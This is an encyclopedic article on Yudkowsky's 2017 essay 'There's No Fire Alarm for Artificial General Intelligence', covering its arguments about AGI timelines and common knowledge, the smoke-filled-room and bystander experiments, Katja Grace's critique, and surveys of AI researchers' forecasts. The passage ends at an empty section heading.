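# "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence": Yudkowsky's essay and the later use of its metaphor

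## What did Yudkowsky's 2017 essay argue?

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) is an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and writer on decision theory. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Yudkowsky argued that nothing short of AGI itself will ever make it common knowledge that AGI is near and that it is socially safe to act on this. Common knowledge here means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. "Fire alarm" has since become a stock phrase in debates about AI risk, often with a looser meaning than his.

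Yudkowsky was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) when he wrote the essay. He had co-founded MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, in 2000. According to MIRI, its founders first wanted to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years they had turned to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Writers disagree on how capable an AI must be to count as AGI. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) sets a high threshold, requiring an AI to be able to do anything a human can, from theoretical physics to getting on with people.

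No AI system of 2017 came close to that, but the field was moving fast, and that year MIRI's leaders became more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. The most famous recent result came from AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. In May 2017 it won all three games against Ke Jie, the world number one. Many people had expected that victory to take longer, according to Fortune's *Google AI Just Beat a Chinese Master in the Ancient Game of Go* (2017). The essay appeared five months later.

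### The alarm and the smoke

Yudkowsky disputed the natural assumption that fire alarms get people to leave by giving them evidence of a fire. He argued that smoke coming from under a door is better evidence than a ringing bell, and he could not recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding that there was a real fire. Yet people leave when the bell rings, and often stay when they see smoke. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, most groups of students stayed put while the room filled with smoke.

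Yudkowsky concluded that people who stay seated in a smoky room do so because they are afraid of looking foolish, not because they think a fire is too unlikely to act on. If doubt kept them there, a fire alarm should move them even less than smoke does, because it is weaker evidence of a fire. In fact, the alarm makes them more likely to leave.

Psychologists call the result pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately worry, see others looking calm, and wrongly conclude that the others are not worried. Grace (2021), in a later restatement of the argument, compared the situation to a game of chicken that nobody means to play. Everyone in the room can see the smoke and can see that the others see it, but nobody knows whether the others think it is a fire. The alarm lets everyone know at once that the others also think so, and they can leave without embarrassment.

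### The plan to wait

Yudkowsky's essay made five replies to a view he kept encountering among AI researchers, that AGI is so far away that nobody can do useful alignment work yet. He thought this amounted to a plan to wait for some unspecified future event that would make it clear to everybody that AGI is coming, and then begin.

Yudkowsky used a comparison from Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, who said that if astronomers spotted an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it that day. Yudkowsky added that anyone who sincerely thought it right to start later would have a schedule of tasks and start dates, and that anyone who put off the work without one was procrastinating. In the MetaFilter thread *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a discussion of the essay on a community weblog, the user zabuni objected that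 nobody can prepare for aliens without knowing what technology they have, or whether they even want to invade. That is a fair point against any particular programme of preparation, but it has less force against what Yudkowsky asked of people who knew of nothing to do, which was to spend two hours by the clock looking for something.

Yudkowsky then turned to history, noting that inventors themselves have thought a breakthrough was decades away, or impossible, shortly before they made it. He cited Wilbur Wright on powered flight and Enrico Fermi on nuclear fission. "I don't see how to do this" feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. He allowed that people who say "fifty years" could be right, but argued that the listener learns very little from it. Another MetaFilter user, thelonius, complained that a couple of anecdotes cannot show how typical such surprises are.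 This seems right, since the two cases establish only that experts can feel far from a breakthrough when they are close to it.

Yudkowsky's third reply was that the best-informed people in a field determine when a breakthrough happens, while everybody else judges how far away it is from what they themselves know. Three months before his reactor ran, Fermi no longer thought it impossible because he knew how to build it. Physicists outside the project did not know how. To know that AGI is decades away, one would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard they are to find, and Yudkowsky thought people were unlikely to know this until the problem was nearly solved. Sarah, a reader who worked on applications of machine learning, replied in the comments on the forum LessWrong. She said secret research could always be far ahead of published work, but new papers from the top conferences disappointed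 her about as often as they impressed her, and she would have expected a different mix if it were.

Yudkowsky then argued that because tools improve, the difficulty of AI work today is a poor guide to how difficult the same work will be in a few years. He had asked on Twitter how many years back one must go before a single computer science graduate with current tools could do in a week anything the whole research community could do with neural networks at that time. The most common answer was five. AI research will also never stop feeling hard, because companies do not pay researchers large salaries for what a student can do in a week. The five-year figure covers only things somebody has already done, so it does not show how quickly impossible tasks become possible.

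Yudkowsky's last and bluntest reply was that confident talk of distant AGI had no model of progress behind it, not even a mistaken one. He argued that anyone able to say what AI cannot do in ten years should find it easy to say what it cannot do in two. But when he put the two-year question to a panel of eminent researchers, most of them said nothing. He also cited a survey in which the forecast shifted by decades depending on how the question was worded.

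Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models* (2017), called this treatment of the panel unfair. To find the least impressive impossible feat, a person has to decide what "impressive" and "very confident" mean, list candidates and search among them, so panelists who were silent may have been thinking. Mowshowitz also denied that long-range forecasts must rest on short-range ones. Someone might believe that machine learning will master many more tasks but never become AGI, and this belief would give them almost no basis for predicting the next two years. One reader compared this to forecasting the climate without forecasting the weather. Another found such views suspicious, because a forecast is hard to prove wrong if no impressive result would make the forecaster expect AGI sooner. Mowshowitz seems right about the logic, though he too believed that most of the people in question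 were saying what suited them.

### Why every milestone stays arguable

Yudkowsky did not deny that there would be evidence of danger, which he compared to smoke, but he argued that people can always dispute it. He also gave a reason why such disputes are especially likely with AI.

Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task demands. When a program first succeeds at a task, observers learn only that its ability has reached the task's difficulty. They can respond by raising their estimate of the program's ability or by lowering their estimate of the task's difficulty. The first impressive feats that machines achieve will also tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Yudkowsky therefore thought sceptics had a point when they stopped calling a thing "AI" as soon as a machine could do it, a habit that enthusiasts complain about.

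Yudkowsky used the 1997 victory of IBM's computer Deep Blue over the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, as his example of a feat that mostly taught people about the task. Deep Blue won with a moderate amount of chess knowledge and an enormous amount of blind, fast search, as The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997) described it two months later. Chess turned out not to need methods that carry over to much else, although some had believed that a machine champion would require progress towards AGI. *AI as Sport* (1997), a review in the journal *Science*, treated the match as the end of 22 years of engineering and as a major sporting event.

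Attention moved to Go, where brute search fails. The New York Times' *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (2002) reported the Go programmer David Fotland's view that a strong Go program would teach more than chess had about making computers think like people. When AlphaGo came out, Yudkowsky read the paper on its design and drew a different lesson from the one he had drawn from Deep Blue. AlphaGo applied fairly general techniques to one special case, so he concluded that existing methods probably reached further, and that human general learning ability was less hard to match, than he had thought.

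Others could see the same result as a repeat of chess. Within days, Mowshowitz pointed out that, on some views of AI, Go belongs to a class of well-defined contests that are easier for machines than anyone expected. Yudkowsky conceded that he could not prove his own reading, because there is only one Earth. Records from a thousand Earths might show that a Go championship reliably precedes AGI by ten years. His claim that people had earlier named Go as a thing one sees "before the end" had less support. A LessWrong commenter asked who had said so, and the only answer came from a reader who had kept such a list privately. Fotland's remark does not go nearly that far.

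Yudkowsky added that leading scientists had already published their criteria for believing AGI to be imminent. They would believe it when they could see how to build AGI with their current tools, when their work stopped feeling difficult, or when an AI struck them as really smart in conversation in ways that still seemed magical. He thought the second condition would never be met, and the others only once AGI had more or less arrived.

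### The law of continued failure

Yudkowsky also doubted that a sufficiently alarming event would bring people to their senses, citing what he called the law of continued failure. He imagined a country so careless that it protects every bank account with a nine-digit number stored as plain text. Even after thieves exposed a hundred million of these numbers, he thought, the country would not fix its system, because a country able to respond well to that disaster would never have built such a system. He argued that institutions that fail badly and obviously do not become competent after one more shock. Those that do respond well were usually doing most things right already.

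Yudkowsky had seen a small version of this at MIRI, where people who planned to donate "next year" often still planned to donate "next year" when that year arrived. He acknowledged exceptions, such as students who waited, found good jobs and then donated. He advised anyone who planned to work on alignment later to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they could, and to publish it so that they would be embarrassed if it looked lazy.

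Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky offers a test for readers who believe that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within N years but find this too uncertain to act on. He asks them to imagine that everyone on Earth shares their estimate and agrees that some policy P is the right response. If P now feels quite different, then uncertainty about AGI was not what held them back, because the probability has not changed. The test uses the same reasoning as the example of the smoke and the bell, keeping the estimate fixed and changing only what other people think.

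The test is good but imperfect. If everyone on Earth came to share an estimate, that would be some evidence that it was sound, and many policies work better when everybody follows them, so even a person with no fear of looking foolish might feel differently. Yudkowsky's practical warning does not depend on why a person would feel differently. He wrote that if the agreement ever did arrive, alignment would no longer be a neglected problem, and anyone who had waited for it would be starting sadly late.

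### Three claims that come apart

Later readers have often run together three things that Yudkowsky asserted:

- **No agreed sign.** Nothing before AGI will make it common knowledge that AGI is near and that it is time to act. He stated this flatly.
- **Lasting murk.** Estimates of when AGI will arrive (its "timelines") will stay murky until very near the end. Here he wrote "probably", and "so far as I can presently estimate".
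- **Act now.** People should therefore not wait.

Every researcher might privately reach a precise and correct estimate of when AGI will arrive and still expect colleagues to laugh at it, so clearer evidence would not necessarily provide an alarm. There could also be an alarm while the evidence remained unclear, which is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky's argument. By his own account, a fire alarm works because people have agreed to treat it as a reason to leave, even though it is not good evidence of fire. People might likewise agree in advance on some trigger for AGI, even a rather arbitrary one, so disputable evidence does not by itself rule out an alarm. Yudkowsky needs the further premise that they will not agree. In support, he observed that nobody had yet described such an alarm convincingly, and guessed that any two people who tried would describe different ones.

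Scott Garrabrant, who led a research team at MIRI, explained in the comments how uncertainty could last without anyone making a mistake. He used the example of rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The chance on each roll is 1/20, so the expected wait is 20 rolls. Earlier rolls don't affect later ones, so the expected wait is still 20 after any number of failures, and someone who forecasts "twenty more" just before the 1 appears has reasoned correctly. Breakthroughs in AI would be similar if people learned nothing from each one about how many remained. Another reader objected that people can study AI and learn about it, which they cannot do with a die. The comparison therefore shows how an honest forecaster could be surprised, but not whether AI forecasters are in that position.

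The case for acting now holds without the other two claims. In Russell's alien analogy, an early start would be justified even if an alarm were certain to sound five years before the landing. But the case assumes that useful work is possible today. To support this premise, Yudkowsky mostly referred readers to existing research agendas.

### What the essay predicted

Several of Yudkowsky's statements are definite enough to compare with events:

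- There will be no undisputed, socially accepted sign of AGI ten, five or two years beforehand.
- After the next breakthrough, people still will not know how many more AGI requires.
- Even if it becomes respectable to say that AGI is ten or fifteen years off, open disagreement will continue into the last years or months.
- Late in the day, sceptics will still be pointing out that no AI writes computer science papers or holds a truly sensible conversation.
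- Heads of major AI research groups will still be publishing articles against fear of extinction, and recommending concerns such as biased loan-approval systems instead.
- When only the last piece is missing, the average machine learning researcher will still see AGI as an enormous and distant challenge.
- If a general panic does break out, it will be a coincidence. Something like a Hollywood film will set it off, the reasoning will be terrible, and the panic will fix on relatively trivial dangers.

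He also described a scenario in which many papers show machines meeting deep and frightening challenges at a growing pace, but he said he had made it up to be concrete. He gave a significant probability to a simpler scenario, in which outsiders see little of a secret project until the end, as with the atomic bomb before Hiroshima.

### First reactions

MIRI announced the essay in its October newsletter with passages about lasting uncertainty and the choice of whether to act, and mentioned the alarm only in the title. Readers close to Yudkowsky mostly accepted the thesis and argued about the rest. Mowshowitz agreed that there would be no alarm and that people needed to act at once, and remarked that knowing reliably that AGI was forty years away would itself be "quite the fire alarm". Sarah did not dispute that there would be no alarm, but she thought AGI was farther off than Yudkowsky did,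 expected it to need new theory, and admitted that her own numerical guesses contradicted one another.

The reception on MetaFilter was cooler. A user named zabuni objected to the claim that breakthroughs look decades away until they happen, saying that AI has had the opposite problem and had been "ten years away" for longer than zabuni had been alive. Another user replied that researchers in the late 1990s had been pessimistic even about Go. The long run of failed promises supports Yudkowsky's view that confident dates carry little information, but it also shows how selective his examples were, since he described breakthroughs that came early and none that came late. A third user, who worked in data science and was generally sceptical of Yudkowsky, thought he had described the field accurately. This user felt certain that AGI was more than five years away, but granted that this certainty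 was worth nothing if Yudkowsky's argument was right.

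## Do the smoke experiment and real fire alarms support the analogy?

Psychologists have good evidence that people react more slowly to smoke when they are with others, but it is less clear that they do so for fear of looking foolish, as Yudkowsky thought. Research on real fire alarms gives much less support to his view that alarms work by removing that fear. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argued at length against this view in her 2021 essay *Beyond Fire Alarms*.

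### The smoke-filled room

In their 1968 experiment, Latané and Darley asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. A few minutes later they began puffing white smoke through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror. They ended the trial if nobody had reported the smoke within six minutes of noticing it.

Of the 24 students who sat alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke. Ten others each sat with two actors told to stay calm, and only one of the ten (10%) reported it. In the most informative condition, Latané and Darley put three strangers in the room together, with no actors. Someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups (38%), and only one of the 24 people in these groups reported it in the first four minutes, before the room became unpleasant.

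A group of three should be more likely than one person to report the smoke, because any of the three can do it. If each acted independently and had a 75% chance of reporting, someone would report the smoke in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). For that figure to drop to 38%, each person's chance of reporting would have to fall to about 15%. Eight groups is a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 76%, but even 76% is well below 98%.

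The presence of other people made students less likely to report the smoke, but it is harder to say whether embarrassment was the reason. The students who stayed told the experimenters they had decided it wasn't a fire. Many took the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Nearly all said they had paid little attention to the other people in the room.

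The students may have given these answers to hide their fear, perhaps even from themselves. They may also have been sincere. Someone unsure about a wisp of smoke might see two calm neighbours, conclude that it is probably steam, and have no fear to hide. Latané and Darley preferred this second explanation. It is a problem for Yudkowsky, who argued that doubt about the fire is not what stops people from acting. If the students had convinced themselves that the smoke was steam, doubt did stop them, although it came from looking at one another and not from the smoke.

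Grace added that the experiment cannot show that the groups were wrong, because there was no fire. Three people have more information between them than one, and people on their own may be too jumpy. She also noticed that people in groups took longer to see the smoke. The median student alone noticed it in under five seconds, while the first person in a group took 20 seconds. Latané and Darley thought that people in groups keep their eyes on their own work to avoid seeming to stare.

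### Bystanders who could not see each other

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), a study the same two psychologists published earlier that year, is a problem for any explanation based on being watched. Darley and Latané put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom, then played a recording in which one of the speakers seemed to have a seizure. The students could not see or hear how anyone else was responding, and nobody else on the intercom could see them. Even so, 85% of those who thought they were the only witness went for help before the victim's voice cut out, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other witness and 31% of those who thought there were four.

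Darley and Latané explained this mainly by diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less obliged to act when others could. They did not rule out embarrassment, since the students also worried about overreacting and spoiling the experiment. But many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked whether the victim was all right. Hortensius and de Gelder (2018) have since proposed that other bystanders increase a person's distress, which leads to avoidance and freezing. That would fit the trembling hands, and it involves no calculation about reputation.

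Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 that the smoke study and others like it seemed to establish pluralistic ignorance as the cause. He had been more cautious in *Bystander Apathy*, a 2009 post about the same experiment, where he named diffusion of responsibility as one of two main causes.

The results give him some support. In the seizure study, each witness was less likely to act when there were more witnesses, but the chance that at least one would act by the end of the fit barely changed, although help came more slowly. That chance was 85% with one witness, 86% with two at 62% each (1 − 0.38²), and 84% with five at 31% each (1 − 0.69⁵). In the smoke study, a group of three did much worse than one person. The two emergencies differ in other ways, but an obvious difference is that the people in the smoke could see each other looking calm. The contrast between the studies is what one would expect if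 misleading calm does harm beyond the sharing of responsibility.

### When the danger is plain

Psychologists have run many bystander experiments since then. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results covering more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35), a real but modest effect. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies and when the other bystanders were ordinary participants instead of actors told to do nothing. The 10% figure from the smoke study comes from a room with two such actors, so it is a poor guide to how ordinary groups behave.

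In an earlier experiment by Peter Fischer and others, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of participants who were alone went to help, compared with 6% of those with a companion, according to The Psychologist. A companion made much less difference when the man was a large brute, with figures of 44% and 40%.

Fischer and colleagues explain such results by saying that people recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly. If so, the presence of others inhibits people most when the signs are ambiguous. This fits Yudkowsky's argument, because he expected the signs of AGI to stay ambiguous. It also suggests that stronger evidence would weaken the inhibition even without an alarm, which he was reluctant to grant. However, nearly all of this research is about helping someone else, and few of the experiments resemble a group deciding whether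 to save itself.

At least one rerun of the smoke study survives on film. The psychologist Dominic Abrams told Grace that it was a real experiment with real participants, but his team never wrote it up. He recalled that they also tested three unsuspecting people together, and that people were always slower when they were not alone. One woman in the film, who sat among actors, said afterwards that she had been looking for the slightest reaction from somebody else and had "needed prodding".

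### What people do when the alarm rings

In the film, a smoke alarm also rings as the smoke comes in. The person on their own jumps up to investigate, while the people sitting with actors stay where they are. In a second film that Grace describes, people who hear a fire alarm wait for somebody to tell them what to do. Many become nervous, and quite a few assume that someone will lead them out if it matters. They move very quickly once a person in a vest tells them to go.

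For *Time Delay to Start Evacuating Upon Hearing a Fire Alarm* (1994), Guylène Proulx of the National Research Council of Canada filmed drills in four apartment buildings whose residents knew that a drill was coming that week. Most of those who heard the alarm began to leave after about two and a half minutes, but the times ranged from 30 seconds to over 24 minutes. Before leaving, people got dressed, collected valuables, found children and pets, and looked out of the window or into the corridor to see what was going on.

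Many people do not know what the signal means. In 2001 the National Research Council of Canada described a study in which Proulx and Chantal Laroche played six warning sounds to 307 people in places such as shopping centres and airports. One was the "temporal-three" pattern, the international standard signal for leaving a building at once. Only 6% identified it as a fire or evacuation alarm, compared with 50% for an old-fashioned fire bell. Many took the temporal-three pattern for a busy telephone or an alarm clock, and participants rated it the least urgent of the six sounds, below a car horn. An alarm that most people do not recognise cannot make it common knowledge that everyone should leave.

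Even people who recognise an alarm often ignore it. Proulx and the fire engineer Ken Richardson said in Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Evacuation* (2002) that occupants of large buildings tend to ignore alarms whatever the type of signal, mainly because of false alarms. NFPA Journal (2017), a magazine of the US National Fire Protection Association, reported that employees at an airport had heard so many false alarms that they no longer responded, and the public followed their example. In The Star's *The alarms that cried wolf* (2026), safety experts similarly described residents who stop reacting.

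The research on false alarms suggests that alarms work less well as they become weaker evidence of fire. Yudkowsky could answer that people also learn from each ignored alarm that their neighbours will stay put, so the alarm gradually loses its power to make leaving socially acceptable as well as its credibility. The studies do not separate the two effects, but either would make people less likely to respond after repeated false alarms.

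People do start moving when someone tells them what is happening. In *To Prevent 'Panic' In An Underground Emergency*, Proulx and Sime (1991) describe five evacuations they staged at an underground station in Newcastle, England, giving passengers different information each time. In one, they rang only an alarm bell. They reported only two of the evacuations as rapid and safe, and in both, announcements told passengers what to do. One of these also had staff on the spot.

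### A puzzle about common knowledge

Grace also doubted that Yudkowsky's explanation of alarms makes sense. If alarms rarely mean fire, they can't create common knowledge that there is a fire, though they might create common knowledge of a small risk. Suppose smoke leads each person in a room to think there is a 5% chance of fire, while a bell indicates only a 1% chance. For the explanation to hold, people would have to stay when each has privately noticed a 5% risk, but leave when everyone knows about a 1% risk.

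This is possible in principle. A person who privately puts the chance of fire at 5% might worry that friends will think they are running from a risk of 0.01%. The choice depends on the harm from staying in a burning building (*L*), the nuisance of leaving (*c*), and the embarrassment of leaving without an alarm (*s*). The person leaves when the bell rings if 0.01*L* is greater than *c*, and stays in the smoke if 0.05*L* is less than *c* + *s*. Both can be true only if *s* is greater than 0.04*L*, which means the embarrassment is worse than a 4% chance of the harm.

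If the harm is death, hardly anyone would knowingly accept that trade. The trade is more believable if people are deciding whether to wait one more minute and see what the others do, because a minute's delay usually does much less harm than death. They may then keep deciding to wait one more minute until it is too late.

Grace also argued that anyone who watches a person leave a smoky room can usually see the smoke too, and that if they haven't noticed it, they have no reason to read the departure as fear. She doubted that a group could have common knowledge of the chance of fire an alarm implies, since nobody knows what that chance is. Common knowledge is also fragile, she argued, because a person who has seen people ignore an alarm can no longer be sure that everybody will treat the next one as a reason to leave.

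### How alarms may really work

Grace thought that alarms do several things, most of which have little to do with common knowledge:

- **Waking people.** Her main guess was that alarms help people who have seen no sign of fire, because they are asleep or in another part of the building. She admitted that the evidence was confusing, since she recalled data showing that most people who die in fires are awake.
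- **Authority.** In schools and dormitories, people leave because somebody in charge will make trouble if they don't. Whoever wrote the rule did so long before, at a safe distance, and did not have to look frightened.
- **Noise.** The sound is so unpleasant that even someone with no fear at all wants to get away from it.
- **An excuse.** An alarm gives people a reason to act that does not depend on their own judgment. When Grace gets up because she can smell smoke, people often think she is being foolish, but when an alarm goes off she can look around without embarrassment.

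The excuse is closest to Yudkowsky's idea, but it can work gradually. It can help one person in one conversation, even if nobody knows that everyone else has heard it. Grace thought that people worried about AI already had such excuses in 2021. They could point to what the language model GPT-3 could do, or to Grace's own survey, in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at about 5%.

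If alarms work in these ways, people's stronger response to a bell than to smoke does not prove that the bell removes embarrassment, and Yudkowsky was wrong to infer that it does. They could respond more to a bell because it wakes them, hurts their ears or has the fire brigade's authority. People can arrange that authority beforehand, and Grace went on to suggest that they could build an alarm for AI.

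### Groups that manage without an alarm

Grace denied that people normally sit still until something frees them to act. In this account, somebody asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs and says perhaps, and a third gets up to look. Each person shows a little concern, which makes it easier for the next to show a little more. The group ends up worried or reassured without needing an alarm.

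She gave two examples from her own life. Her boyfriend once came to ask her at three in the morning whether she could smell smoke, and she told him she had already checked the house. Another time, she was in a city square with colleagues when they heard a tremendous bang. The others joked about bombs and changed the subject, but she kept worrying and discreetly looked it up on her phone. She thought the jokes were a real, if timid, way of testing one another's concern. But the second story supports Yudkowsky's view at least as well, because the one person who was still worried hid it.

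Grace's larger examples come from history, and she admitted that she had looked into some of them quickly. She found no single decisive moment for climate change. For the ozone layer, the closest to one was a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which supported the theory that certain chemicals were destroying ozone and led to national bans. Smaller groups had already been worried enough to investigate. Concern about recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from different organisms, began with a few people and grew until scientists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks. Some colleagues opposed them to the end. Grace thought the bombing of Hiroshima was the most natural moment for the whole world to take a danger seriously at once, but it was not clear what "leaving the building" would have meant.

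These cases show that people can act on disputed evidence and that a few who speak early can bring others along, but not that people usually act in time. One reader of Grace's essay offered the Covid pandemic, the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters and continuing global warming as counterexamples. Neither list is a fair sample, because each consists of cases recalled to support a view. The ozone report also looks rather like a fire alarm, because a respected body announced a judgment that others could act on without defending their own.

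### Is it fear at all?

Grace used the name "fear shame" for the hypothesis that people take fewer precautions when others are watching because they do not want to look afraid. She found it plausible because she had felt embarrassed to wear a heavy-duty respirator among people who had none. Then she noticed that many harmless acts feel equally difficult even though they don't make anyone look afraid, such as wearing a cape in public, being the first to dance, or leaving a room full of people filling in questionnaires because hundred-dollar bills seem to be falling past the window.

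She therefore preferred a broader word, "groupstruck", for anyone hampered in any way by other people's attention. Fear shame is only one possible cause. People may also dislike looking odd, enjoy doing what others do, or dread making a scene. They may feel that walking out invites the others to follow, and that it will be humiliating if nobody does.

Grace suggested a way to distinguish this last explanation from fear shame, which is to ask whether saying "I'm just going outside because I'm unreasonably cautious" would make leaving easier or harder. It should make leaving harder for someone who is ashamed of fear, because it admits the fear, but easier for someone who is afraid of seeming to give orders, because it tells others they don't have to follow. Her intuition was that it would be easier. That is weak evidence, but the test is a good one, and psychologists could run it.

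She also pointed out that people are often loud about their fears. Once some of them have left the building, they can keep each other company and look down on those still inside, and a newcomer can join them without standing out. By 2021 the debate about AI had been going on for years and anyone worried could join a crowd, so the smoky room is a poor analogy for it, though a good one for the first person to speak.

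### What is left of the analogy

Much of Yudkowsky's argument does not depend on his account of fire alarms. It does depend on people holding back when a danger is ambiguous and others look calm, and the smoke study supports this whether the cause is shame, misreading or something else. So colleagues' calm is poor evidence of safety, particularly if they are watching each other too. This is useful to know about AI or any other risk, but it does not show how dangerous AI is.

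There is less support for the contrast between smoke that leaves people sitting and a bell that sends them all outside. Real alarms often fail, and when they work, they seem to depend on training, credibility and someone in charge. One reader of Grace's essay guessed that unsuspecting people in a group would usually do the right thing if there were an alarm as well as smoke, and another replied with the 1968 figures. But Latané and Darley's experiment had no alarm, and the film of the rerun shows only people who sat with actors. A direct test would put groups of unsuspecting strangers in the smoke and ring an alarm for half of the groups.

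Another reader used Grace's point to defend Yudkowsky. If most dangers have no fire alarm, the reader argued, that is bad news, because a means of creating common knowledge does not appear unless people work to build it. AGI would be a harder case than fire. Most people have seen fires and practised leaving a building, so a bell can remind them of that experience, but they have no such experience of a machine more capable than they are.

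The gradual escalation Grace describes may also be too slow. People show some concern, see how others react and then go a little further, and a danger that grows quickly leaves time for fewer of these rounds. Grace did not think that anything about fire alarms settled whether there would be enough time in the case of AI. But she said in a footnote that she was more worried about AI than most people, and suspected that everyone would act together too late.

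## Can anyone name in advance a sign that AGI is near?

Grace suggested that people could build an alarm for AI, but someone would have to say in advance what should set it off. Yudkowsky thought this hopeless, because people can rarely predict a breakthrough's timing more than a year or two ahead. His evidence was two historical anecdotes, an exchange at a conference and a survey.

### Wright and Fermi

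Both anecdotes are fairly well supported, though each depends on somebody's memory. According to *Great Aviation Quotes*, Wilbur Wright said in a speech in Paris in November 1908 that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that "men would not fly for 50 years". He added that the mistake had put him off prediction ever since. O'Malley, in *It was encouraging to learn that the work of predecessors*, quotes another version from the biographer Fred C. Kelly, in which Wilbur said "a thousand years" on the way home from the 1901 glider trials.

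Whichever number Wilbur Wright gave, he was probably voicing disappointment, and he did not act as if he believed it. On 18 September 1901 he gave the lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901) to engineers in Chicago. The engineer Octave Chanute, who introduced him, said that the profession had until recently "fought shy" of anything to do with flight. Chanute's remark, made at the time, supports Yudkowsky's view that embarrassment holds experts back.

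The 10% figure for Fermi comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who recalled that in early 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility. When Isidor Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Fermi's reactor ran in December 1942. His estimate was not absurd, since things with a 10% chance do happen, and Szilard and Rabi already took the possibility seriously in 1939. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi had later said nuclear power was fifty years off, but admitted he had lost the citation.

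Two cases like these cannot show how often insiders are surprised. Measuring that would require a collection of forecasts, including forecasts of inventions that never came. Both cases also concern a first success, which may be the hardest kind of event to time. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) accepted that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but pointed out that longer-term progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular. If AI progress is similarly regular, a forecaster can extrapolate from it without knowing what the next idea will be.

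### The least impressive impossible feat

Yudkowsky asked the conference panel to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years, and two of the experts eventually answered. One said that a robot would not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other named Winograd schemas, sentences whose pronouns need common sense to resolve. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" is the trophy. Programs were then getting 50 to 60% of these right, and the expert did not expect them to reach 80 or 90%, whatever techniques people used.

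Within months one program had reached about 70%. When Yudkowsky wrote in October 2017, he thought the prediction had a year left. Language models did not reach about 90% until 2019, so the expert was narrowly right. This was a very good answer, because the question asked for something barely out of reach.

The dishwasher took much longer. In January 2026 the robotics company Figure released a video of a humanoid robot emptying and refilling one by itself in about four minutes. The video does not show how often the robot breaks plates, so people can still argue about whether the feat is done. Experts surveyed in 2020 and 2021 expected that within ten years machines could take over 47% of the time people spend washing dishes, according to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

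Both experts on the panel were therefore right about the two years, which counts against the idea that nobody can make definite predictions over such a period. But the two feats they named in answer to the same question were achieved roughly seven years apart, so choosing one as the sign of AGI would have given a very different date from choosing the other.

The schemas also became less convincing as a test of common sense once models began to solve them. In 2019, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI asked whether the models had acquired common sense or were exploiting accidental patterns in the test, and built a larger and harder set of puzzles called WinoGrande. Their question was reasonable, and it also fits Yudkowsky's prediction that when AI succeeds at a task, people decide the task was easier than they had thought.

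### One survey, two answers

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They asked most of them when machines, working without help, would outdo people at every *task* and cost less, and the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 45 years. They asked the others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and that forecast reached 50% only after 122 years. (Yudkowsky gave the figures as 44 and 121.) Since occupations are made up of tasks, the second date should be little later than the first, if at all.

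Yudkowsky thought this happens when people have no real estimate to give but have a sense of what they ought to say. A reader of the essay suggested a more mundane cause. The people asked about occupations had first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then did the same for a job they expected to be among the last. To be consistent, they had to give an even later date for "all jobs". The reader agreed that the respondents could not have thought about it for long.

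This objection weakens the charge that researchers were saying what their colleagues wanted to hear, but the forecasts are still inconsistent. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected machines to beat people at every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. In all three regions for which Grace and colleagues gave figures, respondents put the automation of AI research at least 80 years away, decades after other researchers expected machines to beat people at everything.

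Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), asked a much larger group the same questions in October 2023. The 50% dates were 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. The gap has been more than sixty years in all three surveys, and they wrote that they do not know why, though they mentioned the earlier questions about jobs as one possible reason. They also found that the answers depended on how the question was framed, which is harder to excuse. Some respondents gave the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of beating people at every task, and their answers implied a wait of 17 years. Others gave the chance for particular years, and their answers implied 34. In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results of a newer survey, from 2024, as "coming soon".

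An estimate that doubles when the question is reversed is useless as a trigger for action. Changes between surveys with the same wording are more informative, because any distortion in the answers is probably similar each time.

### The die and the countdown

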